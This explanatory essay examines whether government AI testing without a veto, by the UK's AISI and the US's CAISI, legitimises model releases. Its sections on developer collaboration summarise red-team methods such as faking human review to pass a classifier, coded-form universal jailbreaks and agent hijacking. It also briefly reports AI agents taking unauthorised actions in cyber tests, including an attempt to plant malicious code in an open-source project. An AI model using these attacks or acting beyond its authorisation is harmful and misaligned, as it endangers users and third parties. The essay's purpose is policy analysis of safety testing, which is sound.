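# Does government testing without a veto lend legitimacy to AI releases?

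## Government testing without a veto, and the charge against it

Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models before their developers release them, a practice called pre-deployment testing. The institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and try to get past the safeguards that should keep users away from those capabilities. Neither institute has the legal power to delay or block a release, so they test without a veto. Under licensing, by contrast, a developer would need an authority's permission to release a model.

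The worry about this arrangement is that the company still decides whether to release the model but gains the use of the government's name. This gain is called legitimation, which means that the public, the courts or politicians accept a release more readily than the test results justify because the government was involved. Whether legitimation happens depends on what the institutes do and on what people believe they do. In the US, since June 2026, it has also depended on what the rest of the government does.

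### What the institutes do, and who decides

The UK government launched its institute in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the jobs of evaluating advanced models, researching AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies and the public. The case for a state tester was that developers' own tests follow no common standard, outsiders cannot check the results, and some tests of national-security risks need secret knowledge that only governments hold. The department also said that the institute is not a regulator and would neither take responsibility for release decisions nor declare any system safe.

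CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and dates from the Biden administration. It manages voluntary agreements with developers, tests their models and gives them feedback, and it also evaluates foreign models. No statute sets out these tasks. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that CAISI has about $15 million this year, while AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. CAISI's technical staff have a strong reputation in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it appears to have more influence within its own government, through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre and a chief technology officer who also advises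 the prime minister on AI.

Claude Fable 5, which the American developer Anthropic had released by June 2026, is the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Governments could test the model only if Anthropic chose to give them access. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had all promised the UK early access in 2023, but such promises are easy to neglect. *Safety first?* (2024), an essay from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies data and AI, cited reporting that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the access it asked for to their latest models. In the US, Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test models before release since 2024. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes coercive regulation of AI, reported in May 2026 that other leading developers had signed up that month.

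Once the testers have access to a model, they choose the tests. AISI's founding paper listed four areas: capabilities that would help criminals or attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators or resist their intervention. The developer still decides how much access the testers get. In 2024 access usually meant sending prompts through the same kind of interface that paying customers use, without seeing the training data.

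The findings then go back to the developer. Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, the document describing the models' tests and risks, lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. No law required Anthropic to fix them before launch, and the decision to release was Anthropic's. AISI could tell the company and ministers that a safeguard was weak, but it could not block the release.

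The model that the institute tests can also differ from the one that the public gets. Small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour and undo its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that this leaves government testers open to a "bait-and-switch", in which they evaluate one version and companies build another into products with billions of users. Its essay describes this as a vulnerability of the system and gives no case of a developer doing it deliberately.

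### The charge in four claims

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the best-known early case against testing without a veto, in an essay that later critics rely on. The essay drew on interviews with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation and found weaknesses in the methods themselves. Developers can game a benchmark by training on it, and a laboratory test of a model reveals little about how an app built on that model will work for particular people in a particular setting. The essay argued that voluntary testing makes these problems worse because whoever grants access also shapes the tests. It compared the arrangement to a drug trial in which the drug company alone sets the standards and the regulator has no power to reject the drug. The Institute concluded that evaluation is "meaningless" without the power to block a release or pull a product, and it asked Parliament to give AISI and other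 regulators that power.

"Meaningless" is too strong. AISI's testers found weaknesses in Fable and in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that the developers thought worth printing, and a developer that learns of a hole in its safeguards can close it without an order. The essay itself grants that evaluations have some value for exploring what models can do. But its complaint is that testing without a veto does too little. The charge that concerns legitimation is different and more serious: that such testing does harm, because it makes a release look better than it is and weakens the case for something stronger. As a causal chain, it has four claims:

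1. Official testing becomes a label. Developers, officials and journalists tell the public that a government body tested the model.
2. People read the label as clearance, that is, as a regulator's permission to put the product on sale.
3. Courts may read it the same way when an injured person sues.
4. Demand for licensing then falls, since the public and lawmakers believe that somebody is already standing guard.

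This chain of four claims is a reconstruction. None of the critics discussed here makes the whole argument, and the Ada Lovelace Institute makes none of the claims in these terms.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), an essay on the American executive order of June 2026, comes closest to stating the claim about labels. It argues that voluntary regulation lets the big developers "borrow the legitimacy of the state" and appear responsible while they keep competitors out. But the essay is mainly about market power and says little about how customers interpret the words "tested by the government". The UK government's own founding paper for AISI offers some support for the claim. It predicted that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI" in the country. The department expected this because the institute would make AI safer, in which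 case the extra acceptance would be earned. Still, the passage shows that from the start officials saw public acceptance as one of the products of testing.

The critics address clearance less directly. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, argued that vetting helps the public and customers only if somebody has actually judged the cleared model safe on the evidence. This assumes that people rely on clearance, but Sexton offers no evidence about how they interpret it. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that businesses are constantly advised to adopt AI "without meaningful assurance", which somewhat weakens the charge, because a business that knows it lacks assurance has not mistaken a test for a permit.

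None of these critics makes the claim about courts. It rests on an analogy with other products, whose makers have long cited a regulator's permission when customers sue, and that analogy needs a supporting argument.

The claim about falling demand assumes that people treat weak oversight as a reason not to want strong oversight. The best evidence that anyone reasons this way comes from people who welcome the result. In May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system for new models, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory and that CAISI's existing tools offered a voluntary path. Within days, the James Madison Institute took up their proposal. It argued that CAISI already tests models rigorously, so the government could get early warning without new legislation, and that a regulatory choke point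 would eventually become a political weapon. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner likewise presented CAISI's agreements as a way to have guardrails without a licensing system. These sources do make the argument, but they don't show whether it persuades anyone who would otherwise have supported licensing.

Testing without a veto can also have the opposite effect and strengthen the case for compulsory rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited AISI's trouble getting access as a reason to legislate. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argued that the American order builds the measurement tools a compulsory regime would need, although it formally rules out licensing. The critics object to labels that are not backed by a power to block releases, not to labels in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute's full report, published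 later in 2024, recommended certification schemes for third-party evaluators alongside possible powers to block releases, according to a summary by UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology.

### The American events of 2026

All of this assumes that the government cannot stop a release. That holds for AISI in the UK, but it became doubtful in the US within a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

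The background was Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Section 3 required officials to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design, with developers, a voluntary framework through which a company could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. NIST, the parent of CAISI, has only a consulting role. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a significant choice to put an intelligence agency in the lead on commercial AI.

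The order's 30-day period runs up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", and the order sets no date for release to the public. Just Security pointed out that press reports of a 30-day review before public release were therefore mistaken, and that nothing in the text limits how long a model may stay with those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. On paper, then, the order created another form of testing without a veto.

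Ten days later, on June 12, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. The directive gave no specifics, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

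The order to withdraw Fable originated outside the testing system. Another company (Amazon, by press accounts) had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who, Sexton noted, had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect.

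The legal basis was also weak. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the US as an export, but according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, this is a strained fit for a chatbot. The Commerce Department's export bureau has taken the position that potential access alone does not count as a release of technology, and a chatbot's future outputs do not yet exist. The models also had no obvious place on the department's control list, because in 2025 the bureau had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

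Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Reports differ on why he lifted them. Fortune (2026) reported Lutnick's statement that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributed the decision to added safeguards. Sexton objected that the administration never explained what had changed to make the model safe.

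On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and wrote that the company had intended an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, collects these statements and treats the sequence as the moment when government approval became a normal step before release.

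The voluntary framework came last. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was complete and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On September 2 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, announced that it had gone to court over its request for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October. Some secrecy is easy to defend, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers game it and might help hackers. But Tech Policy Press suggested that officials could keep their benchmarks classified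 and still publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether their models were under review.

### Is this already licensing?

A government can have a veto over AI releases even if its testing body does not, as the American case shows. CAISI cannot stop a release, but the Commerce Department took a model away from all of Anthropic's customers, acting on a telephone call and an aggressive reading of export law. Sexton concluded that a standing government veto over which models reach the market is "already the status quo".

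Several writers go further and call the result licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step does, because the president now in effect decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Dean Ball, from the other side of politics, took much the same view. He had argued for the voluntary path in May, but wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really set up an involuntary preapproval regime. His main objection was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

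The argument depends on how much freedom OpenAI had when the government asked it to wait. No public order compelled it to. Just Security judged that the courts would swiftly have blocked a permit system with no basis in statute, so a developer that refused might well have won, but it would have had to win quickly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that a developer earns its return on a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and every week of delay shortens that period. Anthropic's models were offline, an example of the alternative to waiting, so a request from the same administration was hard to distinguish from an instruction.

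Even so, "licensing" is too strong a word. Under a licensing regime, a company knows that it must apply, can find out what standard it has to meet, and can usually challenge a refusal. Anthropic released Fable without asking anyone's permission, and the government stopped it afterwards. OpenAI accepted a delay on terms that no outsider has seen. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of a licensing regime, arbitrary and after the fact, but that description better captures which features of licensing are missing. The US government has shown that it can stop a model when it chooses to, but two episodes in one month do not establish that every developer now needs its approval.

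This makes the charge of legitimation harder to assess in the American case than in the British one, and possibly more serious. Anyone who takes AISI's testing of a model as permission to release it is mistaken. But people who read in July that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the green light could correctly infer that the government had permitted the release. They would be wrong to infer from this that the permission was based on a finding about safety. It may have been, but neither the standard nor the grounds are public, and the one office with a mandate to test the models seems to have played only a marginal part in the decision.

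The secret framework may yet affect the British institute too. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents American developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. AISI has no power to demand access, and most of the models it was set up to test are American.

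## What a government-tested label tells a reader, and how developers use it

A reader who hears that a government institute tested a model may assume that the model would not have been released if it had done badly. If the institute has no veto, that assumption can be wrong even though the government-tested label is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how wrong the assumption can be.

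### What the label is worth

Suppose that 10% of the models developers submit for testing are dangerous. Suppose also that 80% of the dangerous models fail the tests, as do 5% of the safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 2,000 models, 200 are dangerous, of which 160 fail and 40 pass. Of the 1,800 safe models, 90 fail and 1,710 pass.

If an authority blocks every model that fails, the public gets the 1,750 of the 2,000 models that passed, and 40 of those, or about 2.3%, are dangerous. If nobody blocks the failed models or publishes the results, the public gets all 2,000, and 10% are dangerous, the same share as without testing. All of them carry the same "government-tested" label, so it does not help a reader tell dangerous models from safe ones. A reader who wrongly assumes the authority had a veto will put the risk at 2.3% when it is 10%.

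Developers may also hold back some failures of their own accord, or repair them.

| What happens to the models that fail | Models released | Dangerous models among them | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority blocks all of them | 1,750 | 40 | 2.3% |
| Developers hold back half of them | 1,875 | 120 | 6.4% |
| Developers release all of them unchanged | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Developers repair all the dangerous ones, then release everything | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% |

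More generally, if developers hold back a fraction *b* of the models that fail, the share of released models that are dangerous is (0.10 − 0.08*b*) / (1 − 0.125*b*). Here 0.08 is the proportion of all models that are dangerous and fail, and 0.125 is the proportion that fail, whether dangerous or not. With these numbers, developers would have to hold back about two-thirds of the models that fail to halve the dangerous share from 10% to 5%.

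The label's value therefore depends on how often a bad result changes a release. A legal veto is one way to make that happen, but the last row of the table shows that effective repairs can do just as well. A veto also achieves little when the tests are poor. If the tests caught only 40% of the dangerous models, about 6.6% of released models would be dangerous even if the government blocked every model that failed. That is slightly more than with a good test whose results developers ignore half the time.

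UK AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. If any vulnerability counted as a failure, every model would fail and readers would learn nothing from the result. But some models are much harder to attack than others. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort it took to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Someone therefore has to decide how weak a model's defences can be before it fails, and for now the developer does so under its own safety policy. In its 2024 *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI wrote that it eventually aimed to define in advance which results cross a threshold.

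Publishing the results would help even without a veto. With the numbers above, 160 of the 250 models that fail are dangerous, so a reader who learned that a model had failed could put the chance that it is dangerous at 64%.

### What happened after bad results

SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), an article from a cybersecurity news site, proposes judging CAISI in much the same way, by whether its assessments "change what gets released and how" rather than by how many models it evaluates. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Neither figure comes with a count of the releases that changed as a result.

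The best evidence of how developers use government testing concerns the flaws they fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, in May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers, which are automated filters. AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially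 stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most of what the safeguards forbid, took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers could get past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then patched. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges in coded form. In response, Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard architecture instead of fixing only that flaw. The testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but Anthropic did not specify which of these they found before a launch, or which institute found them.

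The charge is about testing before release, but CAISI made its most striking discovery in a product already on the market. Its staff had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, where they found two flaws that could have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. Then they combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Government testing clearly helped here, though it didn't protect people who used the product before the fix. OpenAI concluded that continuing work with the institutes can achieve more than a single evaluation before launch.

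Both accounts come from companies with a reason to tell success stories. Developers can safely describe flaws they have fixed, but describing open ones would help attackers, so the published record leans towards repairs for security reasons as well as self-interest. Beaumont confirms from the institute's side that work with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in their biological safeguards. The repairs are real, but outsiders can't work out what proportion of bad results led to one.

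There is much less evidence that testing delays launches. Neither company's account mentions postponing a release because of what AISI or CAISI found, and neither does Beaumont's review of the year. Anthropic gave AISI the final version of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and released the model on June 9, 2026, while AISI was still working on an attack. According to AISI's interim findings, included in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), testers had a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes take it through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one.

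Anthropic had reasons not to treat this result as a failed test. It expected its classifiers to hold up for several days against top experts, and it worried most about a universal jailbreak, which AISI did not yet have. Members of the public had less success against similar safeguards on an older model, finding only two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. AISI also warned that, because its testing window was short and its methods were new, the time its attack took did not show how Fable's safeguards compared with others. Still, Anthropic alone decided that an unfinished attack was no reason to wait.

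Defenders of testing without a veto face an awkward comparison with what happened three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon jailbreak behind the government's order exposed nothing dangerous, because weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Even so, while both models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Because of the government order, a finding that the company considered minor changed the product in under three weeks. AISI's finding looks at least as serious, but it did not stop the launch. Anthropic may have fixed that problem too, but its post on the redeployment does not mention it.

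The same episode shows that changing a release does not always make it safer. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and if Anthropic is right about the Amazon technique, users got little safety benefit in return. As in the example, the government may have blocked a safe model that failed the test by mistake.

A bad result could also narrow a release without delaying it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in a limited preview at the government's request, but did not attribute that request to any CAISI or AISI result. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, the version of Fable without the cyber safeguards, to selected partners, and AISI's tests supported that caution. The institute judged that Mythos could attack a small company's weakly defended network once it had a way in, and the model completed one simulated attack of this kind in six out of ten attempts. However, Anthropic's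 own tests pointed the same way, and the company had already restricted the model's predecessor in April, so AISI deserves little of the credit.

A developer can also avoid a bad result by skipping the test. In September 2026 the technology site eWeek, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A few weeks earlier AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Nothing public shows that the report led to the refusal. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, but Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The example above assumed that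 every model goes to the testers. If developers choose which ones to send, the results for tested models are a poor guide to the rest, and a reader who knows that AISI tested one version of Mythos may wrongly assume that it tested the next.

On this record, bad test results lead developers to make repairs, sometimes substantial ones, but there is no documented case of AISI or CAISI testing delaying a launch. The label therefore has some value, but probably much less than it would if the testers could veto a release, unless the repairs are more complete than anyone has shown.

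### How developers describe the testing

A label misleads more if developers word it to sound like permission. The examples that follow come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, launch posts and other public statements. Companies may choose different words in testimony to lawmakers or in documents for investors. The examples also do not show how Google DeepMind describes its testing by AISI, or how Microsoft and xAI, which signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, will describe theirs.

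Much of the wording developers use reports only that a test took place. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists AISI, CAISI and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as organisations the company has worked with "to conduct additional testing and evaluation of our models". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section each for CAISI and AISI, under headings such as "External Evaluations for Cyber Capabilities", next to a section for a private testing firm. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists AISI's tests of alignment and safeguards among many other evaluations. The companies do not claim official approval in these documents, so a reader would have to infer it.

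The companies also report specific flaws. OpenAI gave the success rate of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. In the 300-page system card for Fable, Anthropic printed AISI's statement that its testers had developed a jailbreak "within a few hours of access". In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also told customers that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, but that AISI "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic would probably not have included this if it wanted to pass off the test as a certificate.

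Claims that imply approval are rare. The clearest is in Anthropic's post on Fable's return, which cites the testers in support of the product by saying that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Readers could not check what CAISI had concluded because, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessment reports that same month. OpenAI came close to such a claim with GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company said that the government knew of its plans for a wider launch and had expressed support for them, barring any concerns in the remaining testing.

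Other passages are borderline. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that outside analysis of its security "builds accountability and trust in our systems", and Anthropic wrote in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that such partnerships make models "more reliable and trustworthy". Anthropic's partner was the US National Nuclear Security Administration, not either of the institutes. Both companies were asking for trust because of work that had improved their products, so that trust is at least partly earned.

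The most troublesome borderline case is an omission by Anthropic. On June 12, after the government's order, the company defended the launch in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that these tests showed them to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". One outside partner had found Fable's safeguards the most robust it had tested, but AISI had explicitly warned against using its results for such comparisons. Anthropic also correctly said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but it left out AISI's progress towards one, which it had disclosed three days earlier.

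None of these passages describes a model as approved, certified or cleared by AISI or CAISI, which weakens the charge that developers routinely present a test as a permit. The two closest examples date from June 2026, when the US government was deciding whether models could go on sale. In 2025, when testing was voluntary, the same companies wrote mainly about flaws and fixes. Two companies are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that developers mention official support when they have some to report and when they most need it.

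Journalists sometimes strengthen the wording. Quartz (2026) repeated Anthropic's defence of Fable but left the company's own staff out of the list of testers, which made it seem that governments and other outsiders had done all the thousands of hours of testing. It also reported that none of these testers had found a universal jailbreak, but did not mention AISI's partial success. OpenAI wrote that it had shared its GPT-5.6 preview partners' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved their participation. Axios may have known more than OpenAI published. SecureWorld's headline describes the companies as "subject to" government reviews that the article describes as voluntary.

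British officials have gone further than either developer. AISI's leaders wrote in 2024 that its tests are not "government safety certificates" (Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*). A year later, the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* said the institute's work gives the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". The accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), credits AISI with helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used, then says the UK can use AI across the economy by "making sure these technologies are safe and reliable". Someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that AISI makes sure AI models are safe, even though its leaders had declined to give that assurance.

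## How the public and professional buyers read regulatory clearance

Most of the evidence on whether people take official involvement as proof of safety comes from drugs, vaccines and tobacco, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the FDA can keep a new drug off the market and judges each one against a legal standard, whereas AISI and CAISI have no veto and have set no pass mark. FDA approval is therefore better evidence of safety than the fact that AISI or CAISI has tested a model. The FDA is also much better known, so its name probably impresses people more.

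### What Americans think drug approval means

The FDA approves a drug when it believes that the benefits outweigh the harms. Two physicians, Schwartz and Woloshin, stress in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* that approval does not mean that the benefits are large, that the drug is very safe, or even that all its serious side effects are known. The studies behind a new drug typically last about 14 weeks and involve about 450 patients, so rare harms often appear only after many more people have taken it.

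In 2011 Schwartz and Woloshin published a randomised trial of how well Americans understand FDA drug approval. They recruited 2,944 adults from a national internet panel of about 30,000 households. According to Global Family Doctor's summary of the trial, *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

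The trial also tested whether a short explanation would change people's choices. Participants imagined that they had vascular disease and could take one of two free drugs with the same side effects. Studies had shown that one drug reduced heart attacks. The other had only been shown to lower cholesterol, a surrogate outcome, meaning a test result that stands in for something patients care about. In the control group, which got no explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. Another group read that nobody knew whether the cholesterol-lowering drug would help patients feel better or live longer, and 71% of them chose the drug that reduced heart attacks. Adding direct advice to ask for such a drug left the figure at 71%.

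Participants also chose between two heartburn drugs with the same known benefits and harms, one approved by the FDA that year and the other eight years earlier. Only 34% of the control group chose the older drug, compared with 53% of people who read that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people use a new drug. Here too, adding advice to the explanation had no further effect.

Every drug in the trial had FDA approval, so approval could not help anyone choose between them. A sentence or two explaining what approval leaves uncertain did help some people. Of those who read the explanation, 29% chose the drug with no proven effect on heart attacks, compared with 41% of those who did not read it. For the newer heartburn drug, the shares were 47% and 66%. The explanation reduced these choices by a little under a third in both cases, but many people still made them.

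The 39% and 25% figures are direct evidence that many people overrate approval, though neither belief had a majority. The choices are weaker evidence, since people may prefer a new drug simply because it is new, which Schwartz and Woloshin themselves call the "new = better" misconception. Explanations seem to affect decisions in other research too. In an experiment by Cherla, telling participants that the FDA had approved a drug on an unvalidated surrogate outcome shifted their decisions by 14.6 percentage points.

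### Emergency authorisation and full approval

In June 2021, most Americans did not know what grade of clearance the COVID-19 vaccines had. They were getting the vaccines under emergency use authorisation, which the FDA can grant in a public health emergency on less evidence than full approval requires. KFF (2021), a health policy research organisation, interviewed 1,888 adults by telephone between June 8 and 21. Just 32% knew that the vaccines had only emergency authorisation, while 21% thought the FDA had already given full approval and 45% were unsure. By then 65% of adults had received at least one dose, so many of them must have been vaccinated without knowing the vaccine's legal status.

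Approval nevertheless seemed to matter to people who were undecided. In the same survey, 31% of unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get a vaccine, as did nearly half of those who wanted to "wait and see". KFF had found similar results in May.

These answers suggest that people were not really thinking about the FDA's standards. If they had been, full approval should have mattered more to those who knew the vaccines lacked it than to those who were unsure or thought the vaccines already had it. But 32% of the unvaccinated adults who knew said that approval would make them more likely to get a dose, almost the same share as among all unvaccinated adults. KFF interpreted "full approval" as a proxy for general concerns about safety. The subgroup was small, so the comparison is rough, but KFF's interpretation fits the widespread confusion about what the FDA had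 decided.

The FDA gave Pfizer's vaccine full approval that August. In September, KFF asked people who had recently had their first dose why they got it. Full approval was a major reason for 15% and the main reason for 2%, while 39% named the rise in cases from the Delta variant as a major reason and 35% named wanting to take part in activities that required vaccination. The 15% figure is probably somewhat too low. KFF asked only people vaccinated in August or September about approval, but reported their answers as a share of everyone vaccinated since June 1, most of whom got their dose before the approval. But vaccination figures also suggest that approval had a small effect. KION's *Full FDA approval of Pfizer’s Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact*, a news report from that October, noted that the seven-day averages were falling again after September 4.

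People said that a higher grade of clearance would reassure them, but few acted on it when it came. Official clearance is therefore less valuable to a company selling a product than the surveys suggested. This gap between what people said and did matters less for legitimation, which depends on whether people accept a release and not only on whether they use the product.

### Tobacco products

Tobacco is a hard test of the claim because most people already know it is dangerous. A law gave the FDA authority over tobacco products in June 2009. In *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, Fix, O'Connor and colleagues (2011) surveyed 678 American smokers by telephone between November 2009 and January 2010, before any of the law's specific measures had taken effect. Only 28% had heard of the law, but 43% thought the government had evaluated their brand of cigarettes, and another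 26% did not know whether it had. Forty-nine percent thought the government could take their brand off the market because of safety concerns.

Many smokers thus assumed the government had tested their cigarettes, although Fix and colleagues had shown them no label. If people make the same assumption about AI models, some will believe the government has tested a model whether or not its developer advertises it. A "government-tested" label would then mostly confirm an existing belief.

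In the same survey, however, 43% of the smokers said government regulation would suggest that tobacco products were more harmful than they had thought, while 52% said it would not. Official involvement can evidently alarm people as well as reassure them. News that government scientists are checking whether a chatbot can help build a biological weapon might also alarm people.

E-cigarettes are a closer parallel to AI, because they are newer and it is easier to misread what clearance means. The FDA, which began authorising them in 2021, weighs the chance that smokers will switch to a product against the chance that people who do not use tobacco will start using it. Authorisation makes an e-cigarette legal to sell, but it does not mean the FDA has found it safe.

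*The impact of exposure to FDA e-cigarette authorization messages on product perceptions* (Wackowski, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports a June 2022 experiment on how people read such an authorisation. Nationally representative samples of 866 adult smokers and 859 people aged 15 to 20 saw an advertisement for a fictional e-cigarette. Some participants saw a version that did not mention the FDA, while others saw one with the claim "authorized for sale by FDA", as plain text, with a stamp or with the agency's logo. A further group saw the advertisement without the claim but also read a fictional news story about the authorisation.

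About 40% of all participants agreed that the claim made them think the product was safe to use, but only 14% to 19% agreed that it made them more interested in trying it. Among adult smokers, the news story lowered ratings of the product's harmfulness compared with cigarettes, but the researchers reported no such effect from the advertisements. None of the messages changed adults' interest in the product. Among young people who had already tried e-cigarettes, those who saw the FDA logo had about six times the odds of being open to using the product. That estimate is very uncertain, since the data were compatible with anything from less than twice the odds to almost 24 times.

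The news story's effect was barely statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. It is still the result most relevant to AI, because people usually hear about government testing from a news report or an announcement, not from a mark on a product. A journalist may also seem more impartial than an advertiser, which would make the same fact more persuasive.

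Interviews help explain how people conclude that an authorised product is safe. *Perceptions of FDA-authorized e-cigarettes and use interest among young adults* (La Capria, Hamilton-Moseley and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews conducted in 2023 with 25 people aged 18 to 29 who did not use tobacco. Most considered authorised e-cigarettes safe to use and less harmful than others. They mentioned "quality control" and "lab testing", and many drew on what they knew of the FDA's work on drugs and medical devices. But many had never heard that the FDA authorised e-cigarettes. One 26-year-old woman said she did not really know what authorisation consisted of, but relied on the agency's general reputation to guess that "these are the safest option to use".

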